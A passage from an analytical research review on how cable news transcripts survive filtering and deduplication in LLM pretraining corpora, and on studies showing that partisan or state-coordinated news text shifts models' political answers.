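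| A guest's answer that breaks off in a dash | Delete it | A dash is not closing punctuation |
| A note on its own line, such as "(CROSSTALK)" | Delete it | One word, no closing punctuation |
| "Right.", with the speaker's surname in front | Delete it | Only two words |
| A guest's full reply | Keep it | Long enough, ends in a full stop |

The surviving text would give a model a distorted picture of cable news. Without the heading, nothing at the top identifies the channel or the date, although names and topics may still reveal them. Most interruptions would disappear, because typists tend to mark them with dashes, and so would many curt replies. The conversation would therefore seem calmer and more orderly than the one viewers heard.

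The same deletions make an audit harder. C4 will have lost many lines such as "(CROSSTALK)" and "(COMMERCIAL BREAK)", so a low count of these stock phrases would be poor evidence that it contains few transcripts. Searching for speakers' names in front of complete sentences is a better way to find transcripts.

The word list is also more likely to remove long documents, because one obscenity quoted in an hour of talk removes the whole transcript. The totals in Dodge and colleagues fit this. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones averaged 430. An hour-long transcript is far longer, at around 12,000 tokens.

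C4 is now an old corpus, and other developers have chosen different rules, but whether a transcript survives can still depend on its layout. Two channels with equally partisan programmes could have very different shares of a corpus because one publishes typed transcripts and the other posts raw captions.

### Two quality filters and opposite results

After applying the simple rules, many developers run a quality filter. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured what such filters do to different kinds of writing. They started with 1.6 trillion raw tokens of Common Crawl text and reduced them to 200 billion by applying simple cleaning rules and removing duplicates. They then sorted every page into one of 24 topics, such as politics or health, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial.

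Wettig and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, to label a sample of 100,000 pages. They then trained two small classifiers to label the remaining pages, using 80,000 pages from the sample and a larger set of labels that took less compute to produce. When the large model gave its format label a fairly high probability, the small format classifier chose the same label 92% of the time. The lowest rate for any single format was 80%.

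They then applied two published quality filters and kept the highest-scoring text from each, about 30 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu scores pages on educational value, as judged by a language model. The DCLM filter scores pages on how closely they resemble a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4.

| Share of all tokens | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
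| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Politics, in any format | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |

The first three rows are formats and the last is a topic, so a political interview counts both as a transcript and as politics. Before filtering, the corpus has more than three times as much text from news articles as from transcripts. After the DCLM filter, it has more from transcripts. Each filter keeps about 15% of the text, so each format's survival rate can be calculated from its shares before and after filtering. The DCLM filter kept about 31% of the transcript text but only 6.5% of the news text, while FineWeb-Edu kept about 10% of the transcript text and 11% of the news text.

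The DCLM filter probably scores transcripts highly because they read like conversation. It also raised the shares of comment sections and question-and-answer forums, which fits that explanation. A developer who picks a filter because it improves scores on science questions may replace news reports with conversational text without noticing.

We can't tell from these figures what happens to cable news, because "audio transcript" is a broad class. Wettig and colleagues define it as a written record of spoken language, which includes podcasts, lectures, speeches, films, court hearings and newspaper interviews. The DCLM filter might double the class's share of the data by keeping transcripts of physics lectures while removing those of *Hannity*. The class also leaves out pages with a cable clip and a short description, which count as "truncated", and articles that quote a broadcast, which count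 as news.

Both filters are public, so a researcher could easily close this gap by scoring a few thousand cable transcripts with each one and comparing pass rates by channel. If one channel's style scored higher, filtering would change the slant of the surviving cable text as well as its amount. Developers can also choose how much of each format to include. Wettig and colleagues tuned one mixture to two benchmarks, which cut the share of transcripts to 0.1%.

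For now, the 2.5% is most useful as an upper bound on cable transcripts' share of that corpus. Classifier errors aside, their actual share must be lower, because the 2.5% covers transcripts of every kind, including podcasts, lectures and interviews.

### How much one full copy would weigh

The caption archive behind *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* allows a better estimate than the rough ceiling of 315 million tokens a year. It contains 2,387,165 segments from January 2013 to March 2025: 801,884 from Fox News, 853,726 from MSNBC and 731,555 from CNN. At about 800 words each, the segments total 1.9 billion words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 2.5 billion tokens, or a little over 200 million a year.

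Zaman and Garimella give a far higher figure, more than a billion words of captions from a single year of prime-time opinion programmes on the three channels. That cannot be right, because they also put the output of such programmes at about forty hours a week, which at 150 words a minute makes 19 million words a year. The smaller number matters if the websites that post transcripts concentrate on the well-known opinion shows, because those shows would supply only about an eighth of the channels' words.

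Cable news is negligible when measured by its share of tokens. One copy of the full archive, which covers everything the three channels said in twelve years, would make up 0.04% of a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Dolma 3 Mix. It would take about 24 copies to reach 1% of a corpus that size.

But how a model writes about politics should depend more on the political text in its training data than on the recipes and product pages. If the large corpus had the same mix of topics as the one Wettig and colleagues sorted, 7.9% of it, or 474 billion tokens, would be about politics. One copy of the cable archive would then equal 0.54% of the political text, and two copies would exceed 1%.

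That sum counts every cable segment as political, even weather reports. Hosseinmardi and colleagues assigned 55% of cable segments to their political and social topics, so the last column below counts only that share.

| Part of a 6-trillion-token corpus | Size in tokens | One copy of all cable talk | Political and social topics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6,000 billion | 0.04% | 0.02% |
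| Political text in any format | 474 billion | 0.54% | 0.30% |
| Transcripts of all kinds | 150 billion | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Political transcripts | 12 billion | 21% | 12% |

The estimate in the bottom row also depends on politics being as common in transcripts as in other formats. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent across the whole corpus, but politics may well be an exception because politicians give so many speeches and interviews. If so, there would be more than 12 billion tokens of political transcripts, and cable's share would be smaller. Even half the estimated share would make cable a noticeable part of what a model learns about how people discuss politics aloud. A test that asks a model to write a panel discussion is therefore more likely to detect cable's influence than one that asks it to summarize a bill.

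A quality filter would change these shares again. If the DCLM filter treated cable like other transcripts, one copy of all cable talk would rise from 0.54% of the political text to about 0.7%. FineWeb-Edu would lower it to about 0.3%. The choice of filter could therefore double cable's share of the political text, but that share would stay below 1%.

Assuming one complete copy overstates the amount of cable text in some ways. The channels have not posted every programme, and cleaning removes much of what they have posted. The archive also counts each airing as a separate episode, and channels that carry 20 to 24 hours of news content a day are likely to repeat some of it, so the amount of distinct speech is probably smaller. But the estimate also omits everything before 2013 and all the articles that quote or imitate cable, which makes it too low in other ways.

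The number of copies is the least certain part of the estimate. A single interview might exist as a typed transcript on the channel's website, as captions in the Internet Archive and as subtitles on YouTube, and Common Crawl may have fetched each page in several snapshots. The wording would differ slightly between versions, so whether the interview appears once or ten times in training data depends on how the developer detects copies.

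## Studies of repeated text: what copies do and what deduplication removes

No one has published how many copies of a cable broadcast end up in a training corpus, and the nearest figure is for local television. In *Reusing the News*, Yanich and Bagozzi (2025) compared the news that 861 local stations broadcast between September and November 2019. They split each transcript into overlapping five-word sequences and called two broadcasts duplicates if at least half of their combined sequences matched. By this strict test, they found pairs of stations duplicating news in 84 of the 210 US television markets.

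Cable may be quite different from the stations Yanich and Bagozzi studied. They counted a pair only if a contract or a common owner linked the two stations and one of them produced no news of its own. CNN, Fox News and MSNBC have separate newsrooms and compete with one another, so copies of their words come mainly from reruns, reposting and repeated crawling.

### Where the copies come from

Common Crawl collects the same pages repeatedly. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when developers looked for near-duplicates and kept only the newest version of each page, less than 20% of the pages that Common Crawl had collected around 2020 remained. A transcript that stays at one address for ten years could enter the archive dozens of times.

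Reruns add more copies. The TV News Archive gives each airing its own page of captions, so a programme that a channel repeats overnight can have two. YouTube clips have automatic captions, and *Does Local News Stay Local?* (2025) collected them for every video on the Fox News and CNN channels. The podcast versions that Zaman and Garimella transcribed are another source of copies. Researchers' datasets also contain copies. *MediaSum* (2021) combines CNN transcripts from 2014–2020 with an earlier collection that goes back to 2000, and splits them into 414,200 interviews.

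Typed transcripts also share stock text. CNN's pages often carry a notice that the page is a "rush transcript" and may change. For MediaSum, researchers collected 269,400 CNN transcripts, so the notice could recur hundreds of thousands of times. A model that reproduces it has probably been trained on CNN transcripts, which would be useful to know in an audit, but the notice has no political content.

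### How software finds copies

Exact matching is the simplest method. A hash function turns each document into a number, and identical documents always get the same number. *Olmo 3* used 128-bit hashes, long enough that two different documents will almost never share one. But changing a single comma changes the hash, so exact matching misses every near-copy.

MinHash finds documents that are similar without being identical. It estimates the Jaccard similarity *s*, which is the number of word sequences that two documents share divided by the number of different sequences in both together. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used it to build FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, with these steps:

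1. Split each document into overlapping five-word sequences.
2. Apply a hash function to every sequence and keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat with 112 different hash functions, so that each document has 112 numbers.
4. Divide these numbers into 14 buckets of eight.
5. Treat two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket.
6. Join overlapping pairs into clusters, and keep one random document from each cluster.

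The method works because a hash function scatters the sequences at random. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and the two minimums agree only if it comes from a shared one. The chance of that is *s*. All eight numbers in a bucket therefore agree with probability s^8, and the chance of a match in at least one of 14 buckets is:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

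For two documents with a similarity of 0.75, the chance that a given bucket matches, s^8, is about 0.10. The chance that all 14 buckets fail to match is 0.90^14, or 23%, so the software catches 77% of such pairs. For a similarity of 0.23, s^8 is about 0.000008, and the software catches only about one pair in 9,000.

Developers also save computing time by limiting which documents they compare. For *Olmo 3*, its developers divided 12.7 billion documents into 32 groups and ran MinHash separately on each, which removed 24% of the documents. If the division was random, ten near-copies of a transcript would mostly have landed in different groups, and about nine would have survived. A third step removed repeated passages of 500 bytes, roughly 90 words. This step can remove a long identical passage that appears in two different documents, but not a short notice.

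### Different transcripts of the same speech

The GDELT Project's *Speaker Identification By Merging Captioning With Rush Transcripts* shows a short CNN exchange from January 2021 both as closed captions and as a typed transcript. The two match on almost every word, but the typed version adds the speakers' surnames, two first names and an extra "yes", and hyphenates "highest-ranking". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, 34 of the 52 distinct five-word sequences appear in both versions, a similarity of 0.65. FineWeb's deduplication settings would catch such a pair only 38% of the time. If the software counts "highest-ranking" as one word, the similarity falls to 0.49 and the chance of catching the pair to about 5%.

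Machine transcripts can differ more. The GDELT Project's *A Deep Dive Exploration Applying OpenAI's Whisper ASR To A PBS NewsHour* compared one hour's human captions with transcripts by several versions of Whisper, a speech recognition model. Between 17% and 20% of the words differed, partly because the captioner had left words out and partly because of style, such as "10" for "ten". If 17% of words changed at random, about 39% of five-word sequences would stay the same, and the similarity would be 0.24. Real differences come in clusters, which affect fewer sequences. If each cluster were three words long, the similarity would be about 0.45.

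True copies with so little overlap are common in newspapers. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, built the NEWS-COPY dataset from scans of 973 American newspapers printed between 1920 and 1977. Research assistants checked every front-page article from four days in that period and grouped those that came from the same original story. Duplicate pairs shared only 23% of their five-word sequences on average, and 19% had no ten-word sequence in common.

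| Two versions of the same text | Similarity | Chance that FineWeb's settings catch them |
|---|---|---|
| Identical page | 1.00 | 100% |
| FineWeb's target for near-copies | 0.75 | 77% |
| CNN captions and typed transcript | 0.65 | 38% |
| PBS captions and Whisper, clustered differences | 0.45 | 2% |
| PBS captions and Whisper, random differences | 0.24 | 0.02% |
| Newspaper articles at the NEWS-COPY average | 0.23 | 0.01% |

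The last row gives the chance for a single pair of average similarity, and many NEWS-COPY pairs are more alike than that. Scanned newspapers are also an imperfect guide to captions. Scanning garbles letters within words, and local editors shortened stories to fit the page, whereas a captioner tries to transcribe everything. But captions go missing when people talk over one another, and "Obamacare" can appear as two words, according to *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV News* (2020). *Many uses, many annotations for large speech corpora* reports that professional typists leave out false starts and filler. Transcripts of a shouting match on a debate show would probably be less alike than those of *PBS NewsHour* were.

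MinHash also misses copies in text that was never scanned. Silcock and colleagues also searched RealNews, a set of about 13 million online news articles from C4. They compared hashing with a neural network they had trained to recognize versions of the same story. The network put 902,019 articles in duplicate clusters, and hashing put 81,994. When the researchers checked a sample of clusters that only the network had found, 80% were real duplicates. Their hashing settings were stricter than FineWeb's, so the gap would probably be smaller with FineWeb's.

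MinHash will almost never match a clip's transcript to that of the full programme, even when the clip is copied word for word. A five-minute clip contains about a twelfth of the words in an hour-long programme, so their similarity can't exceed about 0.08. MediaSum's separate interviews are similarly hard to match to the full CNN transcripts they came from.

Several versions of the same cable transcript are therefore likely to remain after deduplication, though the estimates are based on only one short exchange and one PBS broadcast. A researcher could improve them with little effort by measuring the similarity of a few hundred pairs of captions and typed transcripts from each channel.

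### Why FineWeb keeps copies from different snapshots

Developers sometimes keep copies on purpose. FineWeb draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all the snapshots, working from newest to oldest. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on a sample of those tokens scored little better than models trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

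To find out why, the researchers trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One learned from the 31 billion tokens that had survived. The other learned from 171 billion tokens of deleted text, after the researchers had removed duplicates within it. The model trained on deleted text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online, where the crawler finds them again, while much of the junk appears only once.

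Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models, so they adopted it for FineWeb. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters with fewer than about 100 copies can harm performance. Their benchmarks tested common sense and general knowledge, so they didn't measure how the remaining copies affect political answers.

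In a further test, they kept only one document for each web address, which removed 71.5% of the remaining tokens. The average address had therefore supplied about 3.5 times as much text as a single crawl of it would, though not all of the extra text was repeated, because some pages, such as home pages, change between crawls. At 3.5 copies, a complete cable archive would make up only 0.06% of FineWeb. Even in the smaller Dolma 3 Mix, it would take 24 copies to reach 1%.

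The distribution of copies may matter more than their total. A transcript posted in 2014 has had far more chances to enter a snapshot than one posted in 2023, so keeping every snapshot's copy favours older broadcasts. It also favours channels that keep their transcripts at stable public addresses. If a corpus contained ten copies of CNN's transcripts from 2017–2020 and two of Fox's, the scores in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, weighted by the number of segments from each channel, would average about 48, slightly left of neutral. With equal numbers of copies, the average would be about 59, clearly to the right.

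### What repetition does to a model

Early research was mostly about memorization. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) found that many near-duplicates in C4 were computer-generated pages that differed only in details such as names and dates. Near-duplicates in news collections were often the same article on several sites. Silcock and colleagues report in their review of this research that models trained on the deduplicated data reproduced about a tenth as much of their training text as models trained on the original data.

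The same review describes two studies from 2022. Kandpal and colleagues found that models reproduced a sequence with ten copies in the training data 1,000 times more often than a sequence with only one. Carlini and colleagues found that a model is more likely to continue a training passage word for word if the model is larger, the passage has more copies or the prompt includes more of it. *Merlin* (2026) cites a later finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that near-copies contribute to memorization at about 0.8 times the rate of exact ones. The versions that MinHash misses could therefore still reinforce one another, although the effect presumably weakens as the wording diverges.

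*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) also links copies to memorization. It tests which features of a text predict whether a model will memorize it during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on chosen texts. With WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, ranking sequences only by their number of exact and near copies placed a memorized sequence above an unmemorized one 96% of the time. Ranking them by how well the model already predicted them, the best-known alternative, did so 79% of the time. Copy counts predicted memorization this well only in datasets with a lot of duplication.

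In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating a small part of the training data could worsen a model's predictions of new text, and that the harm was greatest at an intermediate number of copies. Muennighoff and colleagues later found that repeating a whole corpus up to about four times did almost no harm.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how repeated text affects models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, and the researchers varied only the number of copies. The largest model did worst with about 155 copies of a 4.5-million-token collection, when it predicted new text no better than a model trained without repetition using two thirds of the computing power. A few copies of a larger collection did less harm, as did thousands of copies of a tiny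 one.

Larger models were most vulnerable at lower copy counts. Extending the trend to a model with 7 billion parameters would put the worst case at about eight copies, a plausible number for a popular transcript. But that model is 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the trend for exact predictions about very large models. Cable text also makes up far less than 10% of any general corpus, so its repetition is unlikely to damage a model's overall ability.

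### Reciting a passage and adopting its view

These experiments measure whether a model can reproduce a passage or how well it predicts new text, but they don't measure political views. A model might complete a *Hannity* monologue word for word from its first line and still give a balanced answer about the estate tax.

The way pretraining loss is calculated gives some reason to think that exact copies affect what a model can recite more than the views it expresses. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, the sum that training lowers. Once the model has memorized the passage and gives that token a probability of 0.99, the token adds only 0.01, so training on another copy changes the model little. A new segment that makes the same argument in different words still contains many tokens that the model predicts badly, so training on it continues to change the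 model.

Cable news contains many segments that make the same point in different words. If six presenters on one channel make the same point about a bill in one evening, deduplication will treat their segments as six different texts and keep them all, even if it removes every exact copy of every programme.

For a direct test, researchers could train one model on ten copies of 1,000 cable segments and another on 10,000 different segments with the same slant, then compare how much training text each model repeats verbatim and how each answers political questions. The closest existing work is on state media, whose stock phrases some models have memorized.

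### Is repetition a sign of importance?

There is a reasonable case for keeping copies. When hundreds of editors print the same wire story, their choices are evidence that it matters, and keeping only one copy discards that evidence. FineWeb's results also suggest that text that survives on the web for years is better than text that appears once. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a compromise used for a Portuguese corpus. The software keeps one document from each cluster of copies and gives it a weight that rises with the number of copies, up to a limit for very large clusters, which are often spam. Developers can use the weights to repeat documents during training.

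This argument is weak for cable transcripts because few of the copies come from independent editorial decisions. One transcript may have twenty copies because the crawler visited its page twenty times, and another may have two because the channel reran the show to fill an hour overnight. In local television, business arrangements also affect copying. Yanich and Bagozzi found duplication in 51% of station pairs where one station controlled the other by contract, compared with 25% of pairs with a common owner.

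Removing copies would preserve a channel's own judgement of which stories matter. If a channel spends forty minutes on a tax vote and two on a hospital strike, a single transcript still shows that difference. A developer who wanted to give extra weight to important stories could count how many separate outlets ran them, ignoring reruns and repeat crawls.

### How far deduplication is a remedy

Deduplication works well for reducing how much training text models recite, but poorly for reducing slant, because the remaining copy has the same slant as the ones removed. Even perfect deduplication could leave one complete set of cable transcripts, which would be about 0.5% of the political text in a large corpus.

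Deduplication could help correct an imbalance between channels, but current methods might also make one worse. If most copies of Fox's transcripts were identical pages and CNN's existed as captions, typed transcripts and clips, MinHash would keep one copy of each Fox transcript but several versions of each CNN transcript. Neural matching would catch more of these versions and need only modest computing power. Silcock and colleagues ran their neural method on 10 million articles in under 12 hours with a single graphics processor.

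Transcripts also allow a simpler method, because many pages give the channel, programme and date. A developer could group the pages by broadcast, line up their words with an ordinary file-comparison tool, and keep the most complete version. The GDELT Project suggests the same kind of alignment for adding speakers' names to captions. The developer would have to group the pages before other cleaning, since rules like C4's delete the heading that identifies the broadcast.

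## Training experiments: models given partisan, broadcast or state news

The claim that cable news transcripts shape models' political framing assumes that training on such text changes what a model writes about politics. Researchers can test this by training an existing model further on selected texts and comparing its answers before and after. They have done so with American television and radio, partisan articles and Reddit posts, and Chinese newspaper articles that follow government scripts.

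In all of these experiments, the added text changed the model's output. The experiments are less informative about how a small amount of cable news text affects a model that also learns from trillions of other words.

### Television transcripts and survey answers

*Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (Chu et al., 2023) adapts BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to online news, television broadcasts or radio shows. BERT gives a probability for each word that could fill a gap in a sentence, rather than writing text from left to right. The paper uses the adapted models, which it calls "media diet models", to predict the opinions of people who follow those sources.

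The researchers questioned each adapted model with fill-in-the-blank sentences. For a poll on pandemic rules, the sentence might be "Closing restaurants to stop the coronavirus is ___", and the model's answer would be the probabilities it assigned to "necessary" and "unnecessary". These probabilities helped predict how people had answered nationally representative American surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence.

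The television models did about as well as the online and radio models. Eric Chu's doctoral thesis, *Learning human beliefs with language models* (2022), contains an earlier version of the work and also reports predictive power across media and outlets. The predictions were better when people were paying more attention to the news. For cable, the television result suggests that a model can pick up opinions from broadcast speech despite the interruptions and half-finished sentences of live talk.

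BERT's original training data predates the pandemic, so almost any news from 2020 would have taught it something about COVID-19. The adapted models' success may therefore come partly from learning about the subject rather than an outlet's view of it. Comparing models trained on different channels' coverage of the same weeks is a better test of slant.

The match with the surveys also can't show whether outlets persuade their audiences or attract people who already agree with them. This matters much less for the claim about language models than for research on media effects, because in both cases the news text contained information about the audience's opinions, and training transferred some of it to the model's word probabilities.

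### Left and right corpora

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested partisan slant more directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six corpora of similar size, three of news articles and three of Reddit posts. The news came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, as rated by AllSides, which classifies media bias. The Reddit posts came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. The researchers used only established sources, to test whether respectable partisan writing can bias a model. They also used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, to avoid creating hateful models.

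They then continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus. RoBERTa fills in missing words, as BERT does, while GPT-2 writes text from left to right. They measured the effect with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

The researchers had RoBERTa fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote replies, which another model classified as agreement or disagreement.

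Left-leaning corpora generally moved both models towards the left and liberal side, and right-leaning corpora moved them the other way. The most striking shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small. The averages for RoBERTa were:

| Added training text | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
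|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.61 |

The changes from news are about 3% and 4.5% of the scale's 20-point range. These are averages, and shifts in opposite directions probably cancelled out in the calculation, so individual corpora may have moved the model further than the table suggests. A single shift of 6.00 among three Reddit corpora would make the average size of the shifts at least 2.00, but the paper reports 1.60.

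Feng and colleagues suspect that models trained on news differ from those trained on Reddit because news often covers the economy, while political arguments on social media tend to be about social issues. If they are right, cable transcripts might affect a model's social score more than ordinary news articles do, since cable spends so much time on subjects such as abortion and immigration.

The researchers split each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and trained separate models on the two parts. Most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the political centre. The cable channels moved apart in the same period, so recent transcripts may have a stronger effect than old ones.

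When the researchers trained RoBERTa on larger partisan corpora and for more passes, its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score never approached the extremes of 10 or −10. This is some evidence that many copies of cable transcripts would not make a model ever more partisan.

Slant also affected how the models detected misinformation, a task that doesn't involve giving opinions. The researchers trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions for this task on claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. All five were between 86% and 89% accurate, but their mistakes differed. The two versions trained on right-leaning text labelled a false claim about Trump's statements on record crime as true, while the other three models labelled it false. The two versions trained on left-leaning text made the same mistake with a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water bills in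 Flint, Michigan.

The political compass is a crude measure. Critics object to its vague statements, unclear scoring and libertarian bias. The researchers also checked 110 model replies by hand and found that 30 took no clear position. The models are tiny by current standards, with about 125 million parameters in the version of RoBERTa used, so the results are best treated as historical evidence. More recent evidence comes from a model a hundred times larger.

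### Chinese state media in a web corpus

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) follow news that the Chinese state writes or selects from a web corpus to the answers of commercial assistants. The first five of the paper's six studies concern this text, which the researchers call "state-coordinated media". One of the two collections they used contains 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed on government instructions, and that earlier research had traced to official scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

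In the first study, they searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. They broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and compared documents by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here, aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i occurs in each document. If two documents are equally long and neither repeats a sequence, the formula gives the share of sequences they have in common. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

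About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the 189 million Chinese-language documents. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues report that matches to the state's text outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. That ratio counts state text by matching passages but Wikipedia by web address, so it misses any Wikipedia text that appears on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, 0.13% of documents matched. This gives a fairer ratio of about 12 to one, which is still large.

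Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Most shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article. The researchers think direct reprints explain part of the result, but the spread of standard official phrasing across the Chinese web explains more.

A search by web address would have missed nearly nine tenths of this material, and might also miss much of the cable news in an English corpus. Researchers could instead compare an open corpus with the collected captions of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC to find quotations and reposted clips on other sites. The threshold of 0.2 would also allow for differences between captions and typed transcripts. But cable presenters mostly speak freely, whereas Chinese officials and editors have to repeat set phrases, so the indirect spread of cable's wording is probably smaller and harder to detect.

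An additional search used 89,793 transcripts from *Xinwen Lianbo*, the nightly news on the state broadcaster CCTV, and 7.2 million articles from the Xinhua news agency. The match rate was higher than for the scripted articles, and politically sensitive keywords again raised it. Because Xinhua supplied nearly 99% of the texts, the result is weak evidence about television transcripts alone.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the second study looked for signs of memorization. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation was nearly identical to the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as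 for the other phrases.

To test whether official slogans are easy to guess, the researchers counted how many different ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. The state phrases were less predictable than the others, so the models had probably seen them in training. Those phrases could have come from any of the many websites that repeat official language, though, and a model can recite a slogan without favouring the government.

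### Three versions of Llama

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They started with Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model whose training data included very little Chinese, and continued pretraining three versions of it, each on a different set of Chinese documents. The table describes the sets and summarizes the models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?"

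| Added training text | How the researchers chose it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original model, for comparison | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | Newspaper articles traced to government scripts | No, China is a democracy |
| Other state-controlled news | Unscripted newspaper articles, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length | No, China has a hybrid system |
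| General Chinese web text | Random CulturaX documents with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media, matched by length | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |

These answers come from the end of the experiment, when each version had trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens. The researchers also saved each version after every 6,400 examples. They gave the original model and every saved version the same short post-training on 6,706 example tasks, mostly in English, so that the models would answer questions. They then asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each new answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the new answer about half the time.

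After 6,400 training examples of scripted news, they won almost 80% of the time. Those examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, about as much as the three American cable news channels broadcast in six days.

All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable. Part of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, perhaps because people writing in Chinese tend to view China more favourably than people writing in English. A comparison with the original model alone would have overstated the scripts' effect. The other state-controlled news provides a stricter comparison, because it covers similar subjects in the same years. Scripted articles still had the largest effect, so subject matter can't easily explain the difference. However, the match was rough because it relied on topics as broad as local politics.

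A winning percentage also doesn't measure how much the answers changed, because a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing two, scripted news again had the largest effect.

The researchers used LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. The results were similar when they made that set smaller. They also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, and reached the same conclusions.

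In the main experiment, the questions were in Chinese and the post-training was almost entirely in English. When the researchers translated the post-training tasks into Chinese, the added text had a smaller effect. An American assistant usually gets most of its post-training in the language of its users' questions, so post-training may reduce the effect of cable transcripts more than the main result suggests.

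The effect of scripted news also varied with the language of the question. Apart from simplified Chinese, the language of the articles, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean, all of which share some tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English changed too, but less. A language difference would not weaken the effect of cable transcripts, because both the transcripts and most questions about American politics are in English.

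### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this prediction. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language and a reader couldn't tell which had come from the Chinese prompt. Nine research assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

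A larger test used language models as judges. The share of answers about China that were more favourable after a Chinese prompt ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, with GPT-3.5 at 72.6% and GPT-4o at 84.0%. Adjusting the estimates with a sample of human labels made little difference. The larger Claude model and the newer GPT model had the higher shares, so the effect is not limited to small or old models.

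The fifth study repeated the comparison with real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. The questions came from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations, and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers also analyzed Chinese political queries in WildChat separately. Half were requests to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% sought opinions or information. Testing a model only by asking for its opinion therefore misses most of the ways slanted text could reach users.

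These studies can't isolate state media as the cause. Chinese text unrelated to the state may also be more favourable to China, and a company may post-train its assistant differently in each language. But ordinary national pride would not explain why some of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when the prompt was in Chinese, and showed no clear pattern for Britain and the United States.

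The researchers also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company. DeepSeek-R1 gave the more favourable answer about China on 99% of the prompts, a larger gap than any from changing the prompt's language. A developer's choices can evidently matter a great deal, although the two models' training data must also differ.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

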